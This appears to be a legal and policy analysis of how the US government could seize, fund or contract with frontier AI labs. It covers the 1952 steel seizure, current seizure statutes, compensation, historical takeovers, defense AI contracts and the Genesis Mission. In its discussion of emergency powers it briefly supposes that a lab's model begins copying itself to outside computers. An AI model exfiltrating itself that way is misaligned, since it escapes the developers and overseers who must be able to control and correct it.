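Export controls let officials stop a lab's sales, but a president would need different authority to run or own the lab. Congress has often let presidents seize private plants, but usually only during wars or when a company refused a military order. The Constitution also requires the government to pay for what it takes. The seizure laws still in force were written for industrial plants such as shipyards and steel mills, and they are a poor fit for a company whose main asset is a file of model weights.

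### The steel seizure of 1952

In late 1951, during the Korean War, the steel companies and their union failed to agree on a new labor contract. Federal officials could not settle the dispute, and the union called a nationwide strike for April 9, 1952. President Truman thought a stoppage would endanger national defense, so a few hours before the strike was due to begin, he ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take possession of most of the country's steel mills.

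Daily work in the mills hardly changed. Sawyer told the company presidents to stay on as managers for the United States, and Truman's order let the companies go on collecting revenue and paying dividends. Truman reported the seizure to Congress twice, and Congress did nothing. The companies obeyed under protest and sued. The Supreme Court decided *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* on June 2, less than eight weeks after the seizure.

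Truman lost 6–3. In his opinion for the Court, available on FindLaw, Justice Hugo Black found no basis for the order in an act of Congress or in the Constitution. The government admitted that it was not relying on a statute. The Defense Production Act then included a power to requisition property, but the government called that procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. In 1947, Congress had voted down a proposal to let presidents seize plants to prevent strikes. Black also rejected the argument that a commander in chief could take over mills at home to keep an army supplied. After the ruling, the steelworkers went on strike for 53 days.

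Lawyers now rely less on Black's opinion than on a concurrence by Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential actions into three categories:

1. The president acts with the express or implied authorization of Congress. Presidential power is then at its maximum, and a challenger will rarely win.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", in which the outcome is likely to depend more on events than on legal theory.
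3. The president acts against the express or implied will of Congress. The president can then win only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category because Congress had passed several laws on when the government could take over industrial property, and Truman had followed none of them.

If a president seized Tallis, the hypothetical lab from earlier, without citing a statute, government lawyers would argue that the seizure belonged in Jackson's second category, because Congress has never voted on whether to seize an AI lab. Jackson's reasoning makes that argument hard to win, because he looked at how Congress had dealt with seizures of private industry in general. Since then, Congress has let the Defense Production Act's requisition power lapse while keeping several narrower laws with strict conditions. A court would probably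 conclude that Congress meant those conditions to bind the president.

A president would have a better argument in a sudden emergency. Justice Felix Frankfurter left open whether a president could seize property for a short, fixed period if the seizure ended automatically unless Congress approved it. Suppose Tallis's third model began copying itself to outside computers, and officials wanted control of the lab's machines that night. A president who took them for ten days and asked Congress to vote would be in a much stronger position than Truman, who set no end date.

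### The seizure laws still in force

Truman had more statutory power to seize property than a president has today. Title II of the Defense Production Act, which expired in 1953, let him requisition equipment, materials and facilities urgently needed for national defense, once he had tried other ways of getting them. Frankfurter counted at least 16 times since 1916 that Congress had authorized seizures, always with restrictions and usually for a limited period. Three surviving laws could matter to a frontier lab.

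Of the three laws, only *Utilization of industry* (50 U.S.C. § 3816), which dates from 1948, applies in peacetime. *Industrial mobilization* (10 U.S.C. § 4882) applies during a war or when war is imminent. The oldest, a 1917 law (50 U.S.C. § 82), applies only in wartime.

| Law | Trigger | What the president may take | What the owner gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 3816, Title 50 | A company refuses or fails to fill a military order | Any "plant, mine, or other facility" of that company | Fair rental |
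| Section 4882, Title 10 | War or imminent war, and a refused order | A plant that makes military supplies or could readily do so | Fair rental |
| Section 82, Title 50 | War | Any factory or part of one, even without a refused order | Just compensation, with half of the president's figure paid at once if the owner disputes it |

Under section 3816, the Defense Department might order a version of Tallis's model. If Tallis refused, the president could take possession of its facilities and operate them to produce what the department had ordered. Willful refusal is a felony punishable by up to three years in prison. The law has no expiry date and does not require an emergency. A 1991 executive order lets cabinet departments place such orders but leaves the decision to seize a plant with the president.

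The conditions are fairly demanding. Congress must already have authorized the purchase of the goods for the exclusive use of the armed forces or the atomic energy program. If the order is worth more than $25 million, the government must notify the armed services committees and wait until Congress has been in session for 60 days. The law lets either chamber veto the order during that time. The Supreme Court struck down such single-chamber vetoes in 1983, but the notice and waiting period may well still apply.

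Tallis could also prevent the seizure by filling the order. If Tallis refused, the government could use the facility only to make what it had ordered. Section 3816 would therefore put heavy pressure on a lab that refused to sell to the military, but would be of very little use to a president who wanted to stop a dangerous training run or merge two labs.

### Whether a data center is a plant

Section 3816 covers "articles or materials", while the Defense Production Act's allocation power also covers services. Most of Tallis's customers send questions to its model over the internet, which looks much more like a service. The department could order a copy of the weights instead, but in 2015 a federal appeals court held that "articles" in a trade law meant physical things and excluded files sent electronically. Tallis's lawyers would cite that ruling first, though it does not bind a court interpreting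 section 3816, and the government could ask for the weights on a disk.

The word "facility" is easier for the government to satisfy. In December 1944, President Roosevelt had the Army seize stores and warehouses of the retailer Montgomery Ward under a law covering plants, mines and facilities that produced things useful to the war. A district judge ruled that selling goods was not producing them. An appeals court read "production" broadly and reversed, and the Army gave the business back before the Supreme Court could settle the question. If a retailer's warehouse can count as a production facility, a data center that produces AI models probably can too.

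But Tallis rents its machines from a cloud company, which owns the data center. Section 3816 lets the president take a facility "of such person", meaning the company that refused the order, and the cloud company hasn't refused one. The president might get Tallis's offices and perhaps its rights under the lease. Officials could take the data center only if they placed an order with the cloud company and it refused, and a cloud company with many other customers would have strong reasons to fill the order.

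The wartime laws extend further. Section 4882 does not define when war is "imminent", and a court would be reluctant to question a president who said war was imminent during a confrontation over Taiwan. Section 82 defines a factory to include a building used for "any process", which describes a data center well. But Congress last declared war in 1942, so a judge might first have to decide whether an undeclared war counted.

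None of these laws mentions files. If officials took over the building where Tallis keeps its weights, they would have the weights in practice, and they could argue that the weights are part of the facility, just as rolling machines are part of a steel mill. Tallis could reply that the laws provide for rent, which suggests that the owner eventually gets the property back. The government can return a mill, but if it has copied the weights, returning the original would not restore Tallis's exclusive possession.

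Another law, section 1498 of Title 28, lets the government use patented inventions and copyrighted works without permission and leaves the owner to sue for payment. It could protect officials who already had Tallis's code, but it would not require Tallis to hand over the code, and it does not cover trade secrets.

The three seizure laws also limit the government to occupying and operating property temporarily. Tallis's investors would keep their shares throughout, so a seizure would not be nationalization. A president who wanted permanent ownership would need a willing seller or a new act of Congress.

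### What the owners would be owed

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation for property it takes. Courts usually base this on market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller, and they look at the owner's loss more than the government's gain. In a 1984 case about Monsanto's pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property. Model weights and unpublished training methods would very likely qualify.

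Temporary possession can also be expensive. The Army took over an Omaha laundry in 1942 and used it for most of four years. In 1949, the Supreme Court held that the owner could claim compensation for customers who had gone elsewhere, as well as rent. An AI lab's customers could switch to a rival within days.

The price of a takeover has been rising quickly. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026 (O'Brien, 2026, *Anthropic's $380 billion valuation vaults it next to OpenAI, SpaceX*). Its shares began trading publicly on November 19, and ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) put its market value at that day's close at roughly $1.75 trillion. Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026) put it at $1.3 trillion, perhaps because the two counts include different shares.

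For a president who does not want to ask Congress for money, the most obvious source is the Defense Production Act's fund, which has a $750 million cap on carried-over money. The table compares that cap with several prices. The last row is based on the illustrative assumption that a court would set a fair annual rent at 8% of the company's value.

| What the government takes | Price | Multiple of the $750 million |
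|---|---|---|
| All of Anthropic, at February's valuation | $380 billion | About 500 |
| All of Anthropic, at the lower November figure | $1.3 trillion | About 1,700 |
| All of Anthropic, at the higher November figure | $1.75 trillion | About 2,300 |
| The use of Anthropic for one month, at the higher figure | $11.7 billion | About 16 |

Other sources of money would not be enough either. Congress put $952 million into the fund from fiscal 2010 through 2019, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. If Congress granted the whole $30.4 billion that the Defense Department requested under the act for fiscal 2027, and officials spent all of it on Anthropic instead of its planned uses, they could buy less than 2% of the company. Congress usually lets the department move several billion dollars a year between its accounts, but even $8 billion would buy less than half a percent.

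A single project would need more than one lab. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI is now targeting a private valuation of $1.25 trillion. Anthropic and OpenAI together would cost about $3 trillion, or a tenth of annual US GDP, which supports Belfield's estimate that buying the companies would take trillions. The government would own the shares, so the net cost could be much smaller if the labs kept their value under new ownership.

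Courts generally ignore a fall in value caused by the planned taking itself, so announcing a seizure would not lower the price. It is less clear whether they would ignore a fall caused by an earlier ban on sales. If the government kept Tallis's model off the market for six months and then took the company, Tallis's owners would argue that the ban was part of the taking. The government would answer that it had banned the model for security reasons, and it might win if it had good evidence of them.

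The government can sometimes take property before paying for it. Owners can sue for compensation afterward, and since 1956 a permanent Treasury account called the Judgment Fund has paid court awards against the United States without a separate vote in Congress on each one. A lawful seizure could therefore commit the Treasury to a huge sum that Congress never debated. That risk can lead judges to read a statute narrowly. In 1994, a federal appeals court did so with a telephone law because a broader reading would have exposed the Treasury to large compensation claims. A court asked to read the word "plant" broadly would have a similar reason to refuse.

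The fund would not make a seizure lawful if Congress had never authorized it. Justice William O. Douglas argued in the steel case that only the branch with the power to pay for a seizure can authorize one. Black also noted in his opinion that earlier rulings cast doubt on whether owners could recover money for an unlawful taking, which is one reason the Court was willing to stop the seizure immediately. Tallis would also ask a court to stop its seizure immediately.

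### Past takeovers

American presidents have taken over private businesses in wars, labor disputes and financial crises. TBPN Digest's *A short history of US nationalization* (2026) sorts the cases by economic distress and national security, but this omits labor disputes, the immediate cause of many wartime plant seizures.

| Business | Period of control | Cause | Authorized by Congress? | Result |
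|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railroads | December 1917 to March 1920 | War | Yes, by a 1916 law | Returned to owners, at a loss to the government of more than $1 billion |
| North American Aviation | June to July 1941 | Labor conflict | Disputed | Production resumed and the owners got the factory back |
| Federal Shipbuilding | August 1941 to January 1942 | Labor conflict | Disputed | Returned to owners |
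| Montgomery Ward | Spring 1944, then December 1944 to October 1945 | Labor conflict | Yes, according to an appeals court | Returned to owners |
| Atomic weapons work | 1942 to 1946 under the Army, then under a civilian commission | War | Yes, at first through secret funding | A working bomb in three years and a lasting government program |
| Steel mills | April to June 1952 | Labor conflict during a war | No | Ended by the Supreme Court |
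| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | From September 2008, and still in place in 2025 | Threatened insolvency | Yes, by a law passed weeks earlier | Mortgage lending continued |
| AIG | September 2008 to December 2012 | Threatened insolvency | The loan, but the shares were disputed | The government made a profit of about $23 billion |
| General Motors | July 2009 to December 2013 | Insolvency | Disputed use of bank rescue money | The company survived and the Treasury lost about $11 billion |

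The closest precedent for consolidating AI labs is the federal takeover of the railroads. In the winter of 1917, with trains backing up at the eastern ports, President Wilson put competing lines under one federal administration without buying them. In March 1918, Congress guaranteed the owners payments based on their average income over three earlier years. The companies got their railroads back after 26 months, well after the fighting had ended. The government could treat AI labs the same way if Congress passed a similar law.

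Roosevelt's plant seizures were narrower. Before the United States entered World War II, *Executive Order 8868* (Roosevelt, 1941) directed the Navy to run the Federal Shipbuilding yard in New Jersey until the president decided that private operation would meet the needs of national defense. *Executive Order 9473* (Roosevelt, 1944) put the War Department in charge of International Nickel's plants around Huntington, West Virginia, after a series of stoppages. The department had to leave within 60 days of finding that production had recovered. By then Congress had given Roosevelt clear authority through a June 1943 law on wartime labor disputes.

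In the steel case, Truman's lawyers relied heavily on the 1941 seizure of North American Aviation in California. Jackson had defended that seizure as Roosevelt's attorney general, but he refused to treat it as a precedent for the steel seizure, partly because North American was already bound by contracts to supply the government. A frontier lab that had signed defense contracts would resemble North American a little more than the steel mills did. The contracts would not authorize a seizure by themselves, but they would give the government an argument that Truman's lawyers lacked.

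For the Manhattan Project, the Army built new laboratories and factories rather than taking over an existing industry, and hired companies and universities to run them. Congress paid about $2 billion, mostly without knowing what it was for. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 then created the Atomic Energy Commission, which began work in January 1947 and owned the country's bomb material and the plants that made it. Companies could not own nuclear reactors until 1954. Congress could easily create this monopoly because there were almost no private owners to compensate.

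The rescues of 2008 and 2009 show how a president can get control of large companies with money that Congress voted for other purposes. After the Senate blocked a rescue of the carmakers in December 2008, President Bush lent them money from a fund that Congress had created for "financial institutions". General Motors needed the next loan to survive, so the Obama administration was able to push out its chief executive, Rick Wagoner, in March 2009, more than three months before the Treasury owned any shares in the new GM.

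The insurer AIG handed over nearly 80% of its shares in September 2008 in return for an $85 billion loan from the Federal Reserve. In 2015, a trial judge ruled that the Fed had no power to demand the shares, but he awarded no damages. An appeals court later threw out the ruling because the shareholder who sued had no right to bring the claim. Congress has since barred the Fed from making emergency loans designed to rescue a single failing company, so a president who wanted to repeat the deal with an AI lab would need another source of money.

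None of the usual causes of a takeover applied to the leading labs in early December 2026. No declared war or strike threatened their work, and investors were eager to fund them. Anthropic lost $104 billion from January through September, largely because of a single unusual charge, but it raised roughly $81 billion in its first public share sale (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Insolvency could still become the easiest route to a takeover. If investors lost confidence, a lab with enormous computing bills might accept terms like those GM accepted, and the government would not have to use a seizure law.

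### Whether a seized lab would keep working

Officials who took over Tallis could probably keep its current model running, since the weights would be on the servers and a fairly small team could maintain them. But jhallard, who spent several years on the technical side of a frontier lab, expects a seized model to fall behind the best commercial systems within about three months. The takeover would be worthwhile only if the lab could go on to build better models.

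A seized lab would still depend on people who can resign. California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, and many senior researchers are rich enough to ignore a bonus. In jhallard's scenario of a forced takeover, people stop working late and start documenting every decision to protect themselves. Three or four important researchers leave within a month, though there is no dramatic walkout. Managers reorganize the teams around the gaps, and work on the next model falls behind schedule.

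This scenario is invented, and its author assumes that the staff would object to the government's aims, but there is some real evidence for the risk. In November 2023, before the board took Sam Altman back, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft. They had a ready employer and a great deal of money at stake. Tallis's researchers would have several such employers if the government seized only their lab, but far fewer if it took over every leading American lab at once.

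Past plant seizures offer only limited reassurance about taking over an AI lab, because strikers often welcomed government control, which put pressure on an employer who had rejected their terms. The steelworkers stayed at their jobs while Truman held the mills, and went on strike when he lost them. At an AI lab, managers and researchers might oppose the takeover together, and the government could not easily force them to stay. Even during World War II, Congress refused Roosevelt's 1944 request for a law that would let the government direct civilians to essential jobs.

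Replacement staff would struggle because much of what a lab knows is not written down. In jhallard's account, an experiment may succeed for reasons nobody understands, and a large training run may disappoint until someone with the right experience works out what went wrong. Meta hired leading researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars, but as of early 2026 it still had not caught up with the best labs. Officials could order Tallis's staff to write everything down before they left, but that might not be enough, since Meta did not catch up even with the experts themselves.

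Computing power would be easier to secure, though expensive. The government would have to honor Tallis's contract with the cloud company or negotiate a new one, and it could use a priority-rated order if other customers needed the machines. It would also have to replace lost income. Anthropic took in $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Stan. If a seized lab's customers left because they no longer trusted it with their data, taxpayers would have to cover the computing bills, and the lab would lose the record of how people use its products, which it needs to improve the next model.

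A supporter of public control can point out that contractors have run the country's most secret laboratories for 80 years. The government owns Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, where scientists design nuclear weapons, but the employees work for private contractors and are outside the civil service pay scale. AT&T managed Sandia from 1949 to 1993. When Los Alamos changed contractors in 2006 and again in 2018, most of the staff stayed and got a new employer. The government could likewise buy Tallis and hire its old managers to run it, much as Truman kept the steel companies' managers in place when he seized the mills.

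This is a strong answer to the claim that officials would have to manage researchers themselves, because it shows that government ownership, strict secrecy and good science can coexist for decades. But those scientists chose to join a weapons laboratory, and no private company would hire them to design warheads, whereas Tallis's researchers chose a commercial lab whose competitors would immediately hire them to do the same work.

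Los Alamos also had trouble when its scientists had somewhere else to go. Many of the leading ones returned to their universities within months of Japan's surrender. When the Atomic Energy Commission took over in 1947, it found very few usable bombs and a laboratory still recovering from the departures. Congress and the Army rebuilt the laboratory, but that took time, and the United States had no nuclear rival then. In early 2026, jhallard put the American lead over Chinese labs at about seven months.

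Security clearances could cause a further loss, because a classified laboratory would have to exclude Tallis's foreign employees or vet them one by one. The Manhattan Project cleared many scientists who had fled Europe, so officials could manage the problem if they wanted the people badly enough, but it would still slow down the third model.

A willing lab that became a government contractor might therefore work about as well as Sandia does. A lab seized over its staff's objections would more likely keep serving its existing model but fall behind on the next one. The gap between the two outcomes should shrink as AI takes over more of the work, and AI already writes most of the code at the leading labs. According to jhallard, a lab that needs 200 irreplaceable researchers is hard to coerce, while one that 15 executives run with mostly automated research would look much like an ordinary defense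 contractor. The government could wait for that to happen, but Anthropic's price rose more than fourfold between February and November 2026, so waiting may make the company much harder to afford.

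## What the government has bought: defense contracts and the Genesis Mission

Buying a frontier lab would cost over $1 trillion, but the government can use a lab's models for very little money. Since the summer of 2025, federal agencies have obtained models from all the leading American labs, and the Energy Department has begun a large program to apply AI to science. None of these deals is known to let officials decide what a lab trains or releases. But they could make control easier later if they leave a lab dependent on federal business or give the government rights it can use in a dispute.

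### The awards of summer 2025

On July 14, 2025, the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. According to CDAO (2025), the awards were for developing "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of tasks with little supervision. The office wanted them for combat, intelligence and ordinary administration, and it hoped the companies would learn more about military needs.

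A ceiling is the most that the department may pay, and at first it committed far less. The Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) shows that the department legally committed $1,999,998 each to Anthropic, Google and AIQ Phase LLC, apparently the company through which xAI signed. OpenAI had received its award a month earlier, also with an initial commitment of just under $2 million, according to Breaking Defense (2025). The initial commitments to the four companies therefore totaled about $8 million of a possible $800 million.

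The official notice listed July 2026 as the expected end of the work, but Anthropic described its award as a two-year agreement. HigherGov's contract database entry, *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590014* (2025), gives an end date of July 14, 2027. In August 2025, the entry showed no money beyond the first $2 million.

All four awards are prototype agreements, a type of "other transaction" under procurement law. Congress lets the Defense Department use them to develop something new without following most of its ordinary purchasing rules. Those rules can require special accounting systems and standard terms on intellectual property, and many technology companies would turn down a contract rather than accept them. To use a prototype agreement, the department normally has to involve a company that does little traditional defense work, rely on small businesses, or get at least a third of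 the cost from private sources. HigherGov lists Anthropic as a nontraditional contractor.

If companies competed for a prototype award and the prototype succeeds, the form also lets the department give the winner a production contract without a second competition. HigherGov records Anthropic's award as competed, so a $2 million prototype could have led fairly quickly to a contract worth many times as much.

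### Rights over models, data and staff

Under an ordinary defense contract, the government generally gets broad rights in software it paid to develop and much narrower rights in software that private investors funded. It usually buys commercial software under the seller's own license. In a prototype agreement, the two sides can negotiate all of these terms, and the public notices for the four awards do not include the terms agreed.

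The awards very probably did not give the department ownership of any company's main model. Private investors had paid billions for those models, and no company would sell the weights for $2 million. The department could more plausibly have obtained rights to whatever the companies built specially for it, such as software that connects a model to military records, while keeping ownership of its own data.

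Rights are harder to settle when a company adapts a model for the department. Anthropic planned to work with defense staff to fine-tune its models' outputs on the department's data, according to TechRepublic's *Four AI Powerhouses Land $200M Pentagon Contracts to ‘Support US Warfighters’*. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new examples, which produces new weights that draw on both the company's investment and the government's data. Unless the agreement settles who may keep and alter that version, both sides have a reasonable claim to it. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) describes the department's strategies for acquiring rights in AI systems as conflicted.

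The department has no comparable claim on employees. Business Law Today describes the letter in which Google's staff objected to Project Maven, a program that used AI to find vehicles and other objects in drone video. They wrote that "Google should not be in the business of war". Google announced in 2018 that it would not renew the contract. A prototype agreement can name key personnel and require them to have security clearances, but it cannot make them stay, and a lab that loses them may fail to deliver.

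### What the money meant to the sellers

A customer that supplies a large part of a company's income can often get its way by threatening to leave. The table compares the awards with each company's approximate yearly revenue around the time it signed. The OpenAI figure is its annualized revenue as of June 2025, as reported in The Express Tribune's *OpenAI wins $200M US Defence Pentagon deal* (2025). The Anthropic and xAI figures come from press reports of the time.

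| Company | Yearly revenue | The $200 million ceiling as a share | The $2 million obligated as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (all of Alphabet) | About $350 billion | 0.06% | 0.0006% |
| OpenAI | About $10 billion | 2% | 0.02% |
| Anthropic | About $4 billion | 5% | 0.05% |
| xAI, without the social network X | About $0.5 billion | 40% | 0.4% |

Losing its award would have made little difference to Google's finances. The $200 million ceiling was large compared with xAI's revenue, but xAI was reportedly spending about $1 billion a month, so the full amount would have covered about six days of spending. Investors kept xAI running, and the department could not have replaced them with an award of this size.

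The awards also quickly became smaller relative to the companies' revenue as it grew. By the first half of 2026, Anthropic was taking in about $90 million a day, enough to match the whole ceiling in a little over two days and the obligated $2 million in about half an hour.

Larger sums could follow. Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025) reported that the department was asking Congress for billions of dollars for AI and autonomous systems. But most of the roughly $13.4 billion it requested for fiscal 2026 was for drones and other uncrewed vehicles, which frontier labs don't make.

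A defense contract can also be worth more to a lab than its price. Sacra's *xAI Gains Pentagon Inclusion Signal* argues that the award mattered to xAI mainly because it put the company beside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which could reassure business customers. If the department's approval attracts customers, its public disapproval may drive them away, which gives it some leverage beyond the contract money. When it turned against Anthropic in 2026, it also tried to use this leverage.

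### Chatbots, classified networks and one-dollar deals

The military had other ways to get frontier models besides the prototype awards. Months before OpenAI's award, Microsoft had won approval to offer OpenAI's models on its government cloud at the highest level of classification, according to Washington Technology. Anthropic had reached national security customers through partnerships with cloud companies. The CDAO also gave military commands access to several companies' models through an Army workspace run by the contractor Ask Sage, and built models into data systems the department already used.

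In December 2025, the department opened a chatbot service, GenAI.mil, to its roughly three million military and civilian personnel. It began with a government version of Google's Gemini and later added models from xAI and OpenAI. Staff use it for sensitive but unclassified work, such as summarizing rules or drafting reports. Because all the models are available through the same service, the department can add or drop a supplier without having to train staff on a new one.

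Civilian agencies got even cheaper access. In August and September 2025, the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the whole government, announced a series of promotional deals:

- OpenAI offered its business version of ChatGPT to federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year.
- Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of government for $1.
- Google offered Gemini for 47 cents per agency.
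- xAI offered Grok for 42 cents per agency for 18 months.

At these prices, the government could not pressure a lab by threatening to take its business elsewhere. The companies were giving up revenue in the hope that officials would come to rely on their products and pay more later. The government could therefore become dependent on the labs, whereas forecasters of soft nationalization expect the labs to become dependent on the government. An agency that has rebuilt its work around a 42-cent chatbot may have to accept a much higher price when the offer ends, although competition among four suppliers makes this less likely.

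In 2026, the bargaining turned to permitted uses. In a January memorandum, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" language into the department's contracts for AI services within 180 days. This demand started the dispute with Anthropic. xAI accepted it in February for use of its models on classified systems.

OpenAI reached its own classified agreement on February 27. Fortune's *OpenAI in talks with Pentagon after Anthropic blowup* (2026) reported that Sam Altman told employees the government would let OpenAI build its own "safety stack", meaning layers of safeguards around the model. The terms OpenAI later published allow all lawful uses. They also refer to existing laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons, keep the model on cloud servers rather than on weapons or other devices, and involve OpenAI staff with security clearances. OpenAI added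 more explicit language against domestic surveillance a few days later, after public criticism.

Google reportedly gave up more in a classified agreement in April. According to The Information, a technology news site, the agreement lets the government use Google's AI for any lawful purpose. In it, the parties say they do not intend the system for mass domestic surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google has no veto over lawful operations. The agreement also reportedly requires Google to help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request.

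That last term gives the department some say over how the model behaves, which customers don't usually get with a standard commercial product. But it covers only the department's version. Google can presumably leave its public model unchanged, and adjusting filters is a much smaller matter than deciding what to train next. The same limit applies to OpenAI's agreement, in which the company keeps control of the safeguards themselves.

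By early May, eight companies had agreed to supply classified networks. SpaceX was among them because it had bought xAI in February. The others included OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle, Nvidia and a startup called Reflection AI. Having many suppliers gives the department more leverage over contract terms, since it can replace one that refuses them. But no single supplier is likely to earn very much from the department, which makes it harder to use federal business to influence anything outside the contract.

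### The Genesis Mission

The Energy Department's program has a broader aim than the military contracts. Trump created it on November 24, 2025 with an executive order that called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) describes a program to use AI in scientific research, not a state project to build superintelligence. The department aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade.

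The program centers on the American Science and Security Platform, a shared system that is supposed to give researchers computing power, scientific data from decades of federal research, AI models for particular fields, and robotic laboratories that can carry out experiments. Researchers now have to find these separately. A chemist might ask an AI agent to propose new battery materials, test them in a simulation on a government supercomputer, and send the best few to a robot to make. The department's 17 national laboratories, including Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and Argonne, supply most of the data and equipment.

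The order set deadlines counted from the day Trump signed it:

- **60 days (January 23, 2026):** The energy secretary lists at least 20 scientific challenges for the program.
- **90 days (February 22):** The secretary identifies the available government and industry computing resources.
- **120 days (March 24):** The secretary chooses the first datasets and models and plans how to add more.
- **240 days (July 22):** The secretary reviews the robotic laboratories.
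- **270 days (August 21):** The secretary seeks to demonstrate an early version of the platform on at least one challenge.
- **One year (November 24):** The secretary reports to the president on progress, including "measurable scientific advances".

The order also requires the department to write standard agreements for sharing data and models, rules on who owns inventions, and procedures for vetting outside researchers. These rules must cover trade-secret protection. The order does not require any company to join, and a lab that joins does not hand over its weights.

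### Who pays for Genesis

An executive order cannot appropriate money, and the Genesis Mission order repeatedly makes its instructions depend on funding from Congress. The Department of Energy credited some early spending to the 2025 tax law, which the administration calls the Working Families Tax Cut. That law set aside $150 million for scientific AI models. The department's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* describes two of the first projects: the American Science Cloud, which hosts models and data, and a consortium of laboratories that builds scientific models. The American Institute of Physics noted that the early awards seemed to combine new work with programs the department had first opened to applicants in 2024.

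In March 2026, the Department of Energy offered $293 million for research teams and received more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks. It announced 278 awards that summer. Companies took part in more of them than any other type of organization did. In October, the department added $159 million for second-phase projects, according to Graham's *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (2026). There are 12 such projects, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), which would average about $13 million each.

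By July, press reports were calling Genesis a $5 billion program. *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI* (Washenko, 2026) describes contributions from several federal agencies, so the figure seems to be a total from many budgets rather than one new appropriation. Even if the government spent all of it in a single year, it would be about 3% of the cost of a Manhattan- or Apollo-scale effort, scaled to today's economy. Genesis may also take money from other research, though Darío Gil, the under secretary who leads it, disputed reports that his office had diverted research funds to it (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

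Companies have promised more than the department has offered in these competitions. In October 2026, 11 companies pledged AI tools and computing credits worth $2.4 billion to the Genesis Mission Consortium, which coordinates the private partners. Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google also contributed, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026). Credits are cheaper to give than cash because a company can value them at its usual prices and use spare capacity to provide the computing.

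OpenAI's pledge happens to equal the ceiling of its 2025 defense award and is about 100 times what the department obligated when it made that award. *Genesis Mission's Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions* (Host, 2026) explains that companies contribute because they hope for revenue later. As in the one-dollar deals, the supplier bears the expense to get close to the government. This could give officials influence over a company that doesn't want to lose what it has invested in the relationship. It could equally leave thousands of scientists dependent on tools that the companies may stop subsidizing.

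### Results after one year

The Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that the program had 297 research projects at 369 institutions by its first anniversary, with 20 federal agencies taking part. The list of scientific challenges had grown from 26 to 33. One project, Prometheus, will apply AI to designing, licensing, building and operating nuclear plants. Another, GridFM 2.0, is meant to simulate up to a billion situations on the electric grid in 24 hours.

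In its recent announcements, the department uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general. None of these projects involves building superintelligence in Aschenbrenner's sense.

Most of the department's headline results are still inputs, such as grants, partners and computers. That is unsurprising after one year, since a new battery or reactor takes much longer to develop. But it makes the goal of doubling productivity hard to assess, and counting projects will not help much. The annual report that the order requires would be a better test if it showed discoveries that the platform had sped up.

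### Whether the government can train a frontier model

The national laboratories have run some of the world's fastest computers for decades. Most of those machines do scientific simulations, which need different hardware from AI training, so the department is buying systems better suited to AI.

| System | Laboratory | Hardware | Timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | Oak Ridge, Tennessee | AMD chips | Online in 2026 |
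| Equinox | Argonne, Illinois | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips | Announced for 2026 |
| Solstice | Argonne, Illinois | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips | Announced in October 2025 |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge, Tennessee | AMD chips | Expected in 2028 |

AMD is investing in Lux alongside the department, according to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, which runs the machine. StorageReview's *AMD's Lux becomes the first Genesis Mission supercomputer* reported that funded projects should begin using Lux in October 2026. In November, Lux entered the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. The Argonne machines also involve a partnership. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* says that Oracle, a cloud company, would immediately give scientists access to its own Nvidia chips. The department is therefore renting or sharing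 computing power while it waits for its own machines.

Solstice would be large enough to train a very powerful model. A Blackwell chip can do about 2.25 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at a precision that labs commonly use for training. If Solstice used 35% of that capacity, which is fairly normal for a large run, its 100,000 chips would do about 7.9 × 10<sup>19</sup> useful operations a second. In 90 days, they would do about 6 × 10<sup>26</sup>, six times the threshold for controlled model weights in Biden's Diffusion Rule. Equinox, with a tenth of the chips, would reach about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> in the same time.

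Besides a single training run, labs need a great deal of computing power for experiments to find out which methods work and for running the finished model for customers. The national laboratories would also have to take Solstice away from hundreds of other projects for months. The chips come from one company, whose other customers are buying far more of them. By mid-2025, xAI had about 200,000 chips at its first data center in Memphis, although many were of an older generation.

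The laboratories do have some relevant experience. In 2023, Oak Ridge researchers used about 3,000 processors on the lab's Frontier supercomputer to test methods for training a model with a trillion parameters, the learned numbers that make up its weights. They measured how efficiently the machine could train the model but did not finish training it. Finishing the training and then teaching the model to be useful would have required many more people and much more data.

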